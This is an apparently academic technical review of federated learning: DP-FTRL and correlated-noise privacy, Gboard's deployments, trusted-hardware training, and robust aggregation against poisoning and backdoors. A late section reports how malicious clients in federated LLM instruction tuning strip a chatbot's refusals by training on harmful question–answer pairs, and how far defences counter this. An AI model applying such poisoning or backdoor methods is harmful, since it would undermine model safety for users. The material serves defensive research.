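Kairouz and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs no random sampling, called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader). It relies on the fact that the model's weights depend on the running total of all updates so far. If $x_i$ is the sum of the clipped updates in round $i$, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets the step size, then

$$w_t = w_0+\eta\,(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_t).$$

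A single round can therefore be very noisy without much harm, provided that the total stays accurate. If each round adds independent noise with a variance of 1, the noise in the total after $t$ rounds has a variance of $t$.

DP-FTRL avoids this by adding the noise to partial sums, which it arranges in a binary tree. For eight rounds it works as follows:

1. The sums $x_1,\dots,x_8$ are the leaves of the tree. Above them are four sums of two rounds, two sums of four rounds and one sum of all eight, which makes 15 nodes.
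2. The server draws one noise term for each node and uses the same term whenever it needs that node again.
3. For each running total, the server adds up the fewest nodes that cover the rounds so far. After seven rounds it needs the node for rounds 1 to 4, the node for rounds 5 and 6, and the leaf for round 7:
$$\hat s_7=(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+z_{1\text{–}4})+(x_5+x_6+z_{5\text{–}6})+(x_7+z_7).$$
4. The server moves the model by the difference between the new total and the previous one.

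The total for seven rounds contains three noise terms instead of seven. In round 8 the server needs only the top node, so it replaces the three old terms with one new one. The number of terms equals the number of ones in the binary form of the round number, which is 111 for seven and 1000 for eight.

However, each noise term has to be larger, because a phone's update now enters four nodes: its own leaf, a pair, a group of four and the top. The sensitivity of the whole tree is therefore $\sqrt4\,C=2C$, and each term needs four times the variance. After seven rounds the tree's error variance is $3\times4=12$, compared with 7 for independent noise. The tree is more accurate only in long training, where it helps that the number of nodes an update enters and the number of noise terms in a total grow logarithmically with the number of rounds. Over 2,000 rounds an update enters at most 11 nodes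 and no total needs more than ten noise terms, so the variance never exceeds 110, whereas with independent noise it would reach 2,000.

In tests by Kairouz and colleagues, DP-FTRL beat DP-SGD without the sampling benefit at every privacy level. DP-SGD with ideal sampling was more accurate at small $\varepsilon$ for the same computation, but DP-FTRL could match it with a modest increase in computation.

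These sums assume that each phone takes part once. A phone that takes part again changes several leaves and can enter the same higher node more than once. The first published version of the DP-FTRL paper did not account for this in one variant, and Kairouz and colleagues later corrected the theorem and the affected image experiments. In Gboard, a timer on each phone blocks it from rejoining too soon, and the phone doesn't need to know what any other phone does. The privacy calculation then uses the largest number of rounds in which one phone took part and the smallest gap between two of those rounds.

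### Choosing better noise with matrices

The tree is one member of a larger family, which Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, describe with matrices. Let $X$ have one row per round, containing that round's summed updates, and let $A$ be the square matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above. Then $AX$ contains all the running totals. The designer splits $A$ into a product $BC$, and the server adds independent noise $Z$ in the middle:

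$$B(CX+Z)=AX+BZ=A\,(X+C^{-1}Z).$$

The matrix $C$ decides which combinations of rounds receive noise, and $B$ turns the noisy combinations back into totals. If each phone takes part once, its influence on $CX$ depends on the length of one column of $C$, so the longest column sets how much noise privacy requires. Row $t$ of $B$ shows how much of that noise ends up in the total after round $t$. The error variance is the product of the two squared lengths:

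$$\max_j\lVert C_{:,j}\rVert^2\cdot\lVert B_{t,:}\rVert^2 .$$

In the eight-round tree, every column of $C$ has four ones and row 7 of $B$ has three, so their product is again 12. The tree's $C$ is not square, so a generalised inverse replaces $C^{-1}$. Independent noise is the case where $C$ is the identity matrix.

The last form of the equation, $A(X+C^{-1}Z)$, is the one the server uses in training. It adds noise to each round's update, but this noise partly cancels what it added earlier. In the simplest example from Pillutla and colleagues, each round subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of the previous round's noise:

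$$\tilde x_t=x_t+z_t-\lambda z_{t-1}.$$

With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the total after seven rounds contains all of the newest noise term and half of each of the six older ones, so its variance is $1+6\cdot\tfrac14=2.5$. The cancellation reveals a little more about each update, so in an eight-round run the noise variance has to rise by a factor of about $\tfrac43$ to compensate. This raises the variance of the total to about 3.3, which is still lower than with either alternative. For longer training, the best $\lambda$ is closer to 1.

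| Noise | Variance after round 7 of 8 | Highest variance in 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in each round | 7 | 2,000 |
| Binary tree | 12 | 110 |
| Cancelling part of the previous round's noise | 3.3 | 45 |

The values for the tree are for its plain form. Google used a refinement that lowers them somewhat.

A computer can search for much better matrices than these. Google first deployed banded matrices, in which each round's updates enter only a limited number of the noisy combinations. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, report two drawbacks of banded matrices. Before training starts, the designer must estimate the number of rounds and the gap between a phone's contributions, and the server must store hundreds of past noise vectors, each as large as the model. Their alternative, the buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism,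 keeps a few running summaries of past noise that fade at different rates.

In a simulated next-word task at $\varepsilon=2$, the banded matrix reached 23.21% accuracy and an idealised tree 22.54%. The BLT mechanism reached 23.13% with three stored vectors, compared with 342 for the banded matrix. On real phones, BLT was also less sensitive to wrong estimates of the gap. For Indonesian, replacing the tree with BLT lowered $\varepsilon$ from 9.29 to 3.93 with no loss of accuracy.

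### The deployments

In February 2022 Google announced a next-word model for Spanish speakers in Spain that it had trained with DP-FTRL. McMahan and Thakurta believed it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a published formal privacy guarantee. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round, and a phone could contribute at most once every 24 hours. The guarantee was $\varepsilon=8.9$ at $\delta=10^{-10}$, or $\rho=0.81$ under zero-concentrated differential privacy, a related definition that suits Gaussian noise. Google also states its other guarantees as $\rho$, and a smaller value means stronger privacy.

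Repeat visits account for most of that figure. The noise multiplier was 7, so if every phone had contributed only once, the tree would have given a $\rho$ of about $11/(2\cdot7^2)\approx0.11$. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google reduced repeat visits. Google lengthened the timer for Spain to 144 hours, which raised the smallest gap between a phone's visits from 313 rounds to 526. It also trained the models on public web text first, so they needed fewer rounds on private text. The guarantee for Spain improved to an $\varepsilon$ of 5.37, and later to 3.42 when Google replaced the tree with matrix factorisation.

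*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 such models in over 15 countries by February 2024. Their $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, all at $\delta=10^{-10}$, with the lowest value for Portuguese in Brazil and Spanish in Latin America. For the Brazilian model, more than 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 rounds over 14 days, and no phone took part more than twice.

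Large rounds help because the noise only has to hide one phone's contribution. If twice as many phones contribute, the server can double the noise without making the average noisier. Xu and colleagues compared 500 phones per round at a noise multiplier of 0.54 with 6,500 phones per round at a multiplier of 7, and the models performed about equally well.

Larger rounds also use up the population faster, so they work best for widely spoken languages. The population was about 16.6 million phones for Brazil and about 830,000 for Portugal. With 6,500 phones per round, Portugal runs out of new phones after about 128 rounds. The same method therefore gives people in small language communities weaker protection. In the 2024 tests by McMahan and colleagues, the models for Portugal had an $\varepsilon$ between 8.19 and 11.27, while the best one for Brazil reached 0.98.

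The noise did little harm to the suggestions. In five European populations, the private neural networks were about 8 to 12% more accurate than the older models, which counted word sequences. In the United States, users picked the private network's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of a neural network trained without differential privacy, but the private network's suggestions matched the word finally typed 0.11% more often.

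### What these values of ε promise

Suppose someone starts with even odds that a certain phone contributed to a model. Ignoring the tiny $\delta$, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.994, studying the model can shift those odds to at most 2.7 to 1, or 73% certainty. The limit is about 7,300 to 1 with an $\varepsilon$ of 8.9 and about 880,000 to 1 with 13.69, so at those values the theorem alone does not rule out near-certainty.

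Google calls an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 reasonable and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 strong, following the conventions in the guide *How to DP-fy ML*. The practical argument for accepting higher values is that the bound describes the worst possible attack. Xu and Zhang cite auditing research suggesting that real leakage may be much smaller. McMahan and Thakurta argue that even a weak guarantee is useful because it forces developers to limit each user's influence, and better algorithms can then tighten the bound. The fall in $\varepsilon$ from 8.9 to 3.42 in Spain supports their argument.

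The guarantee covers one training run. Google trained separate models for predicting the next word and for ranking candidate words, so a phone that contributed to both has a weaker guarantee overall. A secret typed by a whole family gets less protection than one typed by a single person, because the guarantee treats each family member's phone as a separate unit. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to phones that follow the protocol, and they do not count the privacy loss from a modest number of trial runs used to choose settings.

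Users also had to trust Google to carry out the algorithm, because the server added the noise and nobody outside the company could check that it did. In 2023 Google added secure aggregation for two of the models, which made training notably slower. The server still received the sum of the phones' updates before adding the noise.

### Moving the training into trusted hardware

Google's newest system addresses this lack of outside checks. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a design in which phones no longer do the training. They upload encrypted training data, and Google's servers train the model inside trusted execution environments. These are processors that run a program in isolation, keep its memory encrypted and can prove to outsiders which program is running. The process has four steps:

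1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full training program, written in Python, and digital fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. A phone checks that the policy is in the log. It then encrypts its training data, ties them to that policy and uploads them.
3. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption keys only to machines that prove they are running the approved software.
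4. Those machines train the model with matrix-factorisation DP-FTRL and release only results to which the program has added noise.

The hardware proves which program ran, but someone has to read the program to know whether it is private. Outsiders can do this and check how it adds the noise. Google can still load settings, and even secret code for processing each user's data, while the program runs, so an auditor also has to confirm that nothing loaded this way can weaken the privacy guarantee.

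The system also has to stop the operator from repeating a round. Each repetition would draw fresh noise, and averaging the results would remove most of it. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it has already released the results up to round 200.

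Collecting the data before training brings a further benefit. The program knows how many uploads it has, so it can use every phone equally often and space out its appearances as widely as possible. It no longer has to wait for phones to come online. Google measured the effects on a Japanese and an English model:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed (Japanese) | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days |
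| Most rounds for one phone (English, 5,000 rounds) | 8 | 3 |
| Smallest gap between a phone's rounds (English) | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for $\rho=0.232$ (English) | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| $\rho$ of the model in the live test (English) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time of that model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The old system had reached only 23.9% of the 35.5 million Japanese phones that were available at some point. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million never finished one. The old system also favoured phones that were often available, or available at unpopular hours, so the new system draws on a larger and less biased set of users.

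In the live test, each version of the English model ran on 3.5 million phones. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. The fall in $\rho$ corresponds to a fall in $\varepsilon$ from roughly 7.5 to 4 at $\delta=10^{-10}$, by the conversions in Google's earlier papers. Daly and colleagues also claim better accuracy, but this test showed similar quality with stronger privacy. Developers could instead keep the old privacy budget and use less noise, which should improve accuracy.

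The system may eventually recover the privacy benefit of sampling, which Google had to do without on phones. The operator can currently see which encrypted uploads each round uses. If the program shuffled the uploads or fetched more than it needed, the operator would not know whose data a round contained, and the same noise would give a stronger privacy guarantee. The largest models so far have 10 million weights. Much larger ones may need graphics processors that can be part of the trusted environment.

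### Two objections

The new design replaces trust in Google's server with trust in hardware that has known weaknesses. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the architecture that Google built on, excludes three kinds of attack from its guarantees: physical tampering, processor flaws and side channels. In a side-channel attack, the operator learns secrets from traces such as timing or memory use. On AMD's chips, for example, the same content at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, so the host computer can see whether a value has changed. If an operator learned the noise this way, it could subtract it from the published model and undo the differential privacy. Eichner and colleagues had not built specific protections against this in 2024, and Daly and colleagues still acknowledge that current hardware has limitations.

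Google replies that trust is now divided between the hardware and the platform's operator. According to Eichner and colleagues, privacy fails only if the hardware's protections fail and someone running the platform exploits the failure. They hope to add cryptographic protection against hardware failures later. This is a good answer for users who trusted Google's old server, because they gain a second safeguard. It is weaker for users who distrust Google, because Google both writes the software and runs the service, so their privacy depends entirely on AMD's or Intel's chips.

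Some attacks do not require breaking the chip. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied federated systems that combine updates inside trusted hardware. A malicious operator can restore the hardware's saved data to an earlier state, combine the same updates again with one client left out, and compare the two results to reveal that client's update. Google's design guards against this by running its key service on several machines that together keep a record the operator cannot roll back, and by adding noise that hides the difference any one phone makes. *DIST-FL* also showed that an operator can bias the model by withholding some clients' messages, which differential privacy does not prevent. In the paper's example, leaving out clients with pictures of trucks produced a model that was poor at recognising trucks.

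The other objection is that raw data now leave the phone, although federated learning was originally meant to keep them there. In 2024 Google proposed a new definition of federated learning, under which clients must control their data and decide which programs may use them and how those programs anonymise the results. The definition does not specify where the computation takes place. Daly and colleagues argue that the operator cannot read the uploads and sees only what the published program releases. In the old system the server could receive updates directly unless secure aggregation hid them, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from updates.

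The new system compares favourably with the old one as long as its trusted hardware is secure. If the hardware is compromised, the new system exposes more, because the uploads contain the training text itself. Eichner and colleagues argued that storing encrypted uploads adds little risk compared with combining them immediately in memory, but they were discussing updates that phones had computed, not raw text. Google makes the decryption keys expire, after 30 days in one example, but trusted hardware has no reliable clock of its own, so an operator could keep the keys usable for longer by giving it false times. Someone who copied the stored uploads and extracted the keys could then read what millions of people had typed, whereas the old system never collected that text in one place.

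## Malicious clients and robust aggregation

Google's clipping and noise limit what anyone can learn from one phone's update, but they do not stop the phone from sending a malicious one. Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send any update at all. Several early papers claimed that a single Byzantine client could stop a federated model from learning, and others designed aggregation rules to withstand attackers who control up to half of the clients.

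In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), including two researchers at Google, disputed this. They argued that real attackers control far fewer clients and that defences that need very little computation stop them. Their argument concerns attackers who want to make the whole model worse, not those who want to plant a backdoor. Recent tests on language models have also shown another kind of damage that the classical defences barely reduce.

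### Why one client can control an average

Suppose $n$ clients each send one number and the server averages them. An attacker who wants the average to equal $T$ sends

$$x = nT-\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} x_i .$$

If four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, their sum is 4. A fifth client can make the average −9.2 by sending −50, or 7 by sending 31. A real update contains millions of numbers, and the attacker can do this to each of them. The attacker does not need to know the honest sum exactly, because a large enough value outweighs the rest. Weighting the clients differently does not help. Blanchard and co-workers proved that no linear combination of updates tolerates even one Byzantine client, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recount in *GuardFed*.

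*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced an attack called model replacement, which exploits this weakness. The attacker trains a copy of the shared model that contains a backdoor, then multiplies its update by roughly the number of clients. The server later divides by that number, which cancels the multiplication. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the new shared model is close to the attacker's copy.

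### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the three classical rules for robust aggregation, which other defences often build on.

For each weight, the coordinate-wise median uses the middle value that the clients sent. As long as attackers are a minority, each result stays within the range of the honest clients' values.

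The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. It sorts the values, discards a fixed number from each end and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, it gives update $g_i$ the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $g_i$. The server keeps the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others. The theory requires $n>2f+2$. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, which wastes less of the honest clients' work.

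The table shows the results of these rules for the example above and for five honest clients who disagree. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end, and Krum assumes one attacker.

| Rule | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, −50 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −9.2 | 4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 3.3 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0 |

### What the rules cost when honest clients differ

The right-hand column has no attacker, and the correct answer is the mean, 4. The median and Krum both return 0, so the two clients with unusual data have no influence. If this happens in every round, the model never learns patterns that appear only in those clients' data.

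When a model has many weights, taking the median of each one separately can discard every client's contribution. Suppose three clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), perhaps because each has a rare word that the others lack. The median of every coordinate is 0, so the model does not change.

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided unevenly among 1,000 honest clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy. The trimmed mean matched it, Multi-Krum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%. Much of the loss therefore comes from keeping a single update, and rules that average many clients' updates largely avoid it.

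Heterogeneity does more harm when attackers are present. In part of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, 4 of 20 clients were malicious and tried to ruin a model that recognises handwritten digits. When the clients had similar data, average accuracy across the attacks was 85.9% with the median and 75.1% with the plain mean. When the clients had different mixtures of digits, it fell to 59.7% with the median and 56.5% with the mean, and Krum did worse than both at 45.8%.

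### Attacks that hide inside honest variation

A value like −50 is easy to reject. Baruch and co-workers showed in 2019 that attackers can do better with small changes, in an attack called A Little Is Enough. The attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each weight, and all send

$$x=\mu-z\,\sigma .$$

The attackers choose $z$ so that they and the honest clients further out form a majority. With 50 clients, a majority is 26, so 10 attackers need 16 of the 40 honest clients beyond them. For normally distributed values, this happens at a $z$ of about 0.25. The median then lands near the attackers' value, even though many honest updates look more extreme. With 24 attackers, only two honest clients need to be beyond them, so $z$ can rise to about 1.43. Each shift is small, but the attackers can push in the same direction in every round.

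Fang and co-workers (2020) designed adaptive attacks on specific aggregation rules. Against Krum, the attackers estimate whether honest training is about to raise or lower each weight. They build a model that moves every weight the other way by $\lambda$, run Krum themselves, and reduce $\lambda$ until Krum selects their model. If no value works, they add more crafted copies, which improve one another's scores because they lie close together.

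Both attacks are easier when honest clients differ. A larger $\sigma$ permits a larger shift, and greater distances between honest updates make a malicious one less conspicuous. Li and colleagues say this is why statistical defences that work on similar clients fail on dissimilar ones.

Crude attacks sometimes do more damage in practice than subtle ones. In Zhang's benchmark, A Little Is Enough hardly reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 because the formula made $z$ too small. The most damaging attacks on that dataset included Fang's and two crude ones, sending random noise and reversing the sign of an update.

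### Momentum, clipping and mixing

Honest updates vary for two reasons. Each client computes its gradient on a random batch, and each client has different data. The random part changes from round to round, so averaging over time removes most of it. Karimireddy and co-workers therefore asked clients to send their momentum, a running average of past gradients:

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t .$$

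With $\beta=0.9$, averaging eventually reduces the variance of independent noise to about one nineteenth of its original value, and its standard deviation to less than a quarter. An attack like Baruch's, which hides its changes within this noise, must then make them less than a quarter as large to stay hidden. Averaging does not amplify an attacker's steady push in one direction.

The server combines the momentum vectors by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result $v$ and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

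$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\right).$$

If $v$ is 1.0 and the limit $\tau$ is 1, the result for the five values, including the attacker's −50, is 0.8 instead of −9.2. The attacker still moves the result, but only by $\tau/n$.

Momentum cannot remove the differences in the clients' data, because they persist in every round. Karimireddy and co-workers addressed these differences with bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. If a 0 and a 10 land in the same pair, the rule receives their average, 5. Pairing halves the variance of the honest values, but one attacker corrupts the average of a whole pair, so the rule has to tolerate up to twice the share of bad inputs.

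Allouah and co-workers proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which avoids the random grouping. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a rule such as the median. With $n=5$ updates of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 and $f=1$ suspected attacker, each 0 becomes 2.5, the average of 0, 0, 0 and 10, and each 10 becomes 5, the average of 10, 10, 0 and 0. The median is then 2.5, which is closer to the true mean of 4 than the original median of 0. When the fifth value is −50 and the others are near 1, the median is still 1.0 after mixing.

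In Zhang's benchmark, bucketing performed worst against attacks on accuracy, well behind plain averaging. This is weak evidence against the method, because Zhang and colleagues describe it as applying the robust rule inside each bucket, whereas Karimireddy's design averages inside each bucket and then applies the rule to those averages.

### An error that no rule can avoid

Better aggregation rules can reduce the harm from heterogeneity but cannot eliminate it. Suppose the server receives 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the only other information is that at most two clients are malicious. If the two clients that sent 10 are the attackers, the honest mean is 0. If two of the clients that sent 0 are the attackers, the honest values are 0, 10 and 10, and their mean is 6.7. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases and must output the same estimate, so the estimate is wrong by at least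 3.3 in at least one of them.

The general argument is the same. Let $f$ clients send $a$ and the other $n-f$ send 0. If the clients that sent $a$ are malicious, the honest mean is 0. If $f$ of the others are malicious, it is $fa/(n-f)$. Any answer misses one of these means by at least half the distance between them. Write $G^2$ for the variance of the honest updates in the second case. Substituting it for $a$ gives

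$$\text{error}^2\;\ge\;\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\;G^2 .$$

When the share of attackers is small, the unavoidable squared error is thus proportional to that share multiplied by the heterogeneity. The error grows without limit as the share approaches one half. Karimireddy and co-workers proved that a bound of this order also applies to the trained model, so running more rounds does not help. Allouah and co-workers showed that nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of this bound if well under half of the clients are attackers.

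In a project with two hospitals, like the Swedish pilot, a single malicious hospital makes up half of the participants. If the two updates disagree, no aggregation rule can identify the honest hospital from the updates alone.

A server can get around the bound only with information from another source. In FLTrust, the server keeps a small clean dataset and computes its own update from it. It discards client updates that point away from its own, rescales the rest to the length of its own, and gives more weight to those that match its direction more closely. In the test with dissimilar clients, where the median's accuracy fell to 59.7%, FLTrust kept 90.8%. But the clean data must resemble the clients' data, and federated learning is often used because the server has no such data.

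### The re-evaluation with realistic numbers of attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues accepted that these attacks work in laboratory experiments but questioned the assumptions behind those experiments. Earlier studies typically had 50 to 100 clients, used all of them in every round and let the attacker control 20 to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

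They distinguished two attackers. The first only corrupts the data on devices and lets the ordinary software compute the update. They thought this attacker might reach 0.1% of clients. The second breaks into devices and writes the updates directly, which is more powerful but much more expensive, so they assumed it would reach at most 0.01%. They estimated that buying a phone costs about $25, and the attacker must also pay to evade malware detection and keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with so many compromised phones could make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud than from attacking the model.

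The tests used three datasets: handwritten characters from FEMNIST, the photographs in CIFAR10 and shopping records called Purchase. In each round the server chose only 25 or 50 clients. With plain averaging and no defence, the accuracy was:

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Direct manipulation, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
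| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Elsewhere the paper gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points from corrupted data and 2 from direct manipulation. Under either set of figures the model still learned, which contradicts the claim that one malicious client must prevent learning.

With robust rules, the attacks at these shares of malicious clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even with 1% of clients malicious, most drops stayed below one point. Norm-bounding, which needs the least computation of the rules, did about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. It clips each update, as Google's private training does, and then averages, which takes hardly more computation than averaging alone. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation when a round has thousands. In a longer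 test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients manipulating their updates directly, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm-bounding.

The case for robust rules, including simple ones, is strong, but the experimental set-up makes the case for undefended averaging much weaker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, that is about three clients in FEMNIST, half a client in Purchase and a tenth of a client in CIFAR10. On FEMNIST, 500 rounds of 50 clients would include an attacker only two or three times on average. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that one such appearance is enough to destroy an averaged model, but they scored each run by its best accuracy in any round, so a model that learned well and then collapsed still counted as a success. An operator would get that accuracy only by noticing the collapse and going back to a saved copy.

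Larger rounds also remove the protection of rarely choosing an attacker. If attackers controlled 0.01% of phones, nearly half of Gboard rounds with 6,500 phones would include at least one attacker. However, Gboard's clipping already limits what such an attacker can do.

The assumed percentages are also easier to reach for small languages. In Portugal's population of about 830,000 phones, 0.01% is 83 phones. At $25 each they would cost about $2,000, though the engineering would cost far more.

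The study found that corrupted data did no harm in federations of companies or hospitals, even with plain averaging. It did not test direct manipulation in these federations, on the grounds that contracts and professionally maintained software make it unlikely. That may be true of most such projects, but they then rely on trust between participants, rather than the aggregation rule, to prevent manipulation.

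### Backdoors need less

When an attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy for everyone, the honest clients' updates keep correcting the errors. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs is easier to sustain, because few honest clients have examples of those inputs and their updates do not undo the change. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal it either. One attack trains digit recognisers to misread handwriting from historical documents, which differs from anything in the normal training set. Another, Neurotoxin, changes only weights that honest clients rarely alter, so that the backdoor lasts after the attacker has left.

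*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied a single malicious client that wanted the model to misclassify a few chosen inputs with high confidence. According to Shejwalkar, the attack always succeeded against plain averaging when it targeted a single input. The reassuring results from Shejwalkar and colleagues do not cover backdoors, which they left out of their re-evaluation. They acknowledged in an appendix that changing labels can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, although the same technique does not affect overall accuracy.

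Norm-bounding is a doubtful defence against targeted attacks. In Zhang's tests on CIFAR10, with 4 malicious clients among 20 and data that differed between clients, these attacks succeeded on 55.8% of the attacked inputs under plain averaging and 58.3% under norm-bounding. The trimmed mean did no better, at 61.7%. Multi-Krum cut the rate to 8.2%, but on handwritten digits the attacks still succeeded 54.6% of the time. Shejwalkar's group considers 20% an unrealistic share of attackers for phones. A consortium of 20 companies would reach that share with four dishonest members, or with one intruder who had access to four.

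A backdoor can fail on most test images even when many clients are malicious. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, fine-tuned only the last layer of an image model that the server had already trained on sketches. The backdoor worked on 21.9% of test images when 3 of 10 clients trained on pictures with a trigger, and on 31.3% when 5 of 10 did. These attackers followed the protocol and did not enlarge their updates. FLTrust lowered the two rates to 1.8% and 4.0% with no measurable loss of accuracy, using 1,000 sketches that the server had kept from its own training. Fine-tuning an existing model is a favourable case for FLTrust because the server may already have suitable data.

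### Language models that clients fine-tune together

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) showed how malicious clients can make a chatbot answer dangerous requests that it should refuse, by training on harmful questions paired with helpful answers. The clients can take these pairs from public safety datasets or have another language model write them. The attack reduced the model's safety rate by as much as 70%. Six classical defences, including the median and Krum, raised the safety rate by at most 4 percentage points.

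Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between honest and malicious updates. Honest clients train the model to answer ordinary questions fully and directly, and malicious clients train it to answer harmful questions the same way, so a rule that searches for distant updates finds none. The team instead repaired the finished model by briefly fine-tuning it on safe examples generated by a language model. This raised safety by up to 69 points without requiring them to identify the malicious clients.

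Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, found instead that a simple linear classifier could recognise malicious updates from changes in the model's first layer. The server then gave the clients that sent them less weight. The ten clients, three of them malicious, fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them.

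| Aggregation | Safe by keyword rules | Safe by a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attackers | 90.8% | 75.8% |
| Averaging | 51.7% | 14.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5% | 11.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 20.6% |
| Best version of the classifier defence | 91.9% | 77.1% |

The findings are compatible because malicious updates may lie no further from the centre than honest ones and still differ in a direction that a classifier can learn from labelled examples. But the test was unfair to the classical rules, because the server sampled only three clients per round and Krum's theory requires at least five to tolerate one attacker. With three malicious clients among ten, attackers also form a majority of the sample in 18% of rounds, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can work in those rounds.

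The classifier defence also has weaknesses. It was trained on the same kinds of harmful data that the attackers used, it needs all clients to start from the same random seed, and it transfers poorly to other models. The best version relies on a second copy of the LoRA matrices that each client trains only for inspection. An attacker who breaks the protocol could train that copy on harmless data.

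LoRA also creates a problem for aggregation. Many systems average its two matrices separately, although only their product changes the model. In one dimension, if one client sends the factors 1 and 1 and another sends −1 and −1, each pair has a product of 1, but the averaged factors are both 0, so the model does not change. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes a poisoning attack on systems of this type. Checking each matrix separately is not enough to determine how their product will affect the model.

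Results for plain text prediction are less extreme. When *FedLNS* (2026) raised the share of malicious clients training a GPT model from 0 to 40%, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, increased by 28% with averaging, 18% with the median, 17% with Multi-Krum and 48% with norm-bounding. The paper's own method, which examines the model's normalisation layers, limited the increase to 3%. However, the model's perplexity was about 1,250 even without attackers, roughly the uncertainty of a random choice among 1,250 words, so these results are weak evidence of how useful models would behave.

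Much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences in set-up. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies vary so much in their data, client mixtures and attacks that their defences are hard to compare. The tests on language models use small groups with 20 to 50% attackers, so they do not refute Shejwalkar's argument about services with millions of phones. But they weaken the case for using classical rules in small consortia, where a few members can be a large share of the group and harmful behaviour need not produce an unusual update. All of these rules also require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

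## Hiding updates while checking them

Robust aggregation requires the server to read the clients' updates, but the risk of gradient inversion is a reason to hide them. Several systems try to check updates while keeping them hidden, but each one needs extra computation, loses some accuracy or requires trust in another party.

### Masks that cancel

The usual way to hide updates is secure aggregation. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a version at Google for phones that often lose their connection. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates 2, 3 and 5. A and B agree on the mask 1, A and C on 2, and B and C on 4.

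| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1, +2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | −1, +4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | −2, −4 | −1 |
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In general, client $u$ with update $x_u$ sends

$$y_u=x_u+\sum_{v}p_{u,v}\pmod R,\qquad p_{u,v}=-p_{v,u}.$$

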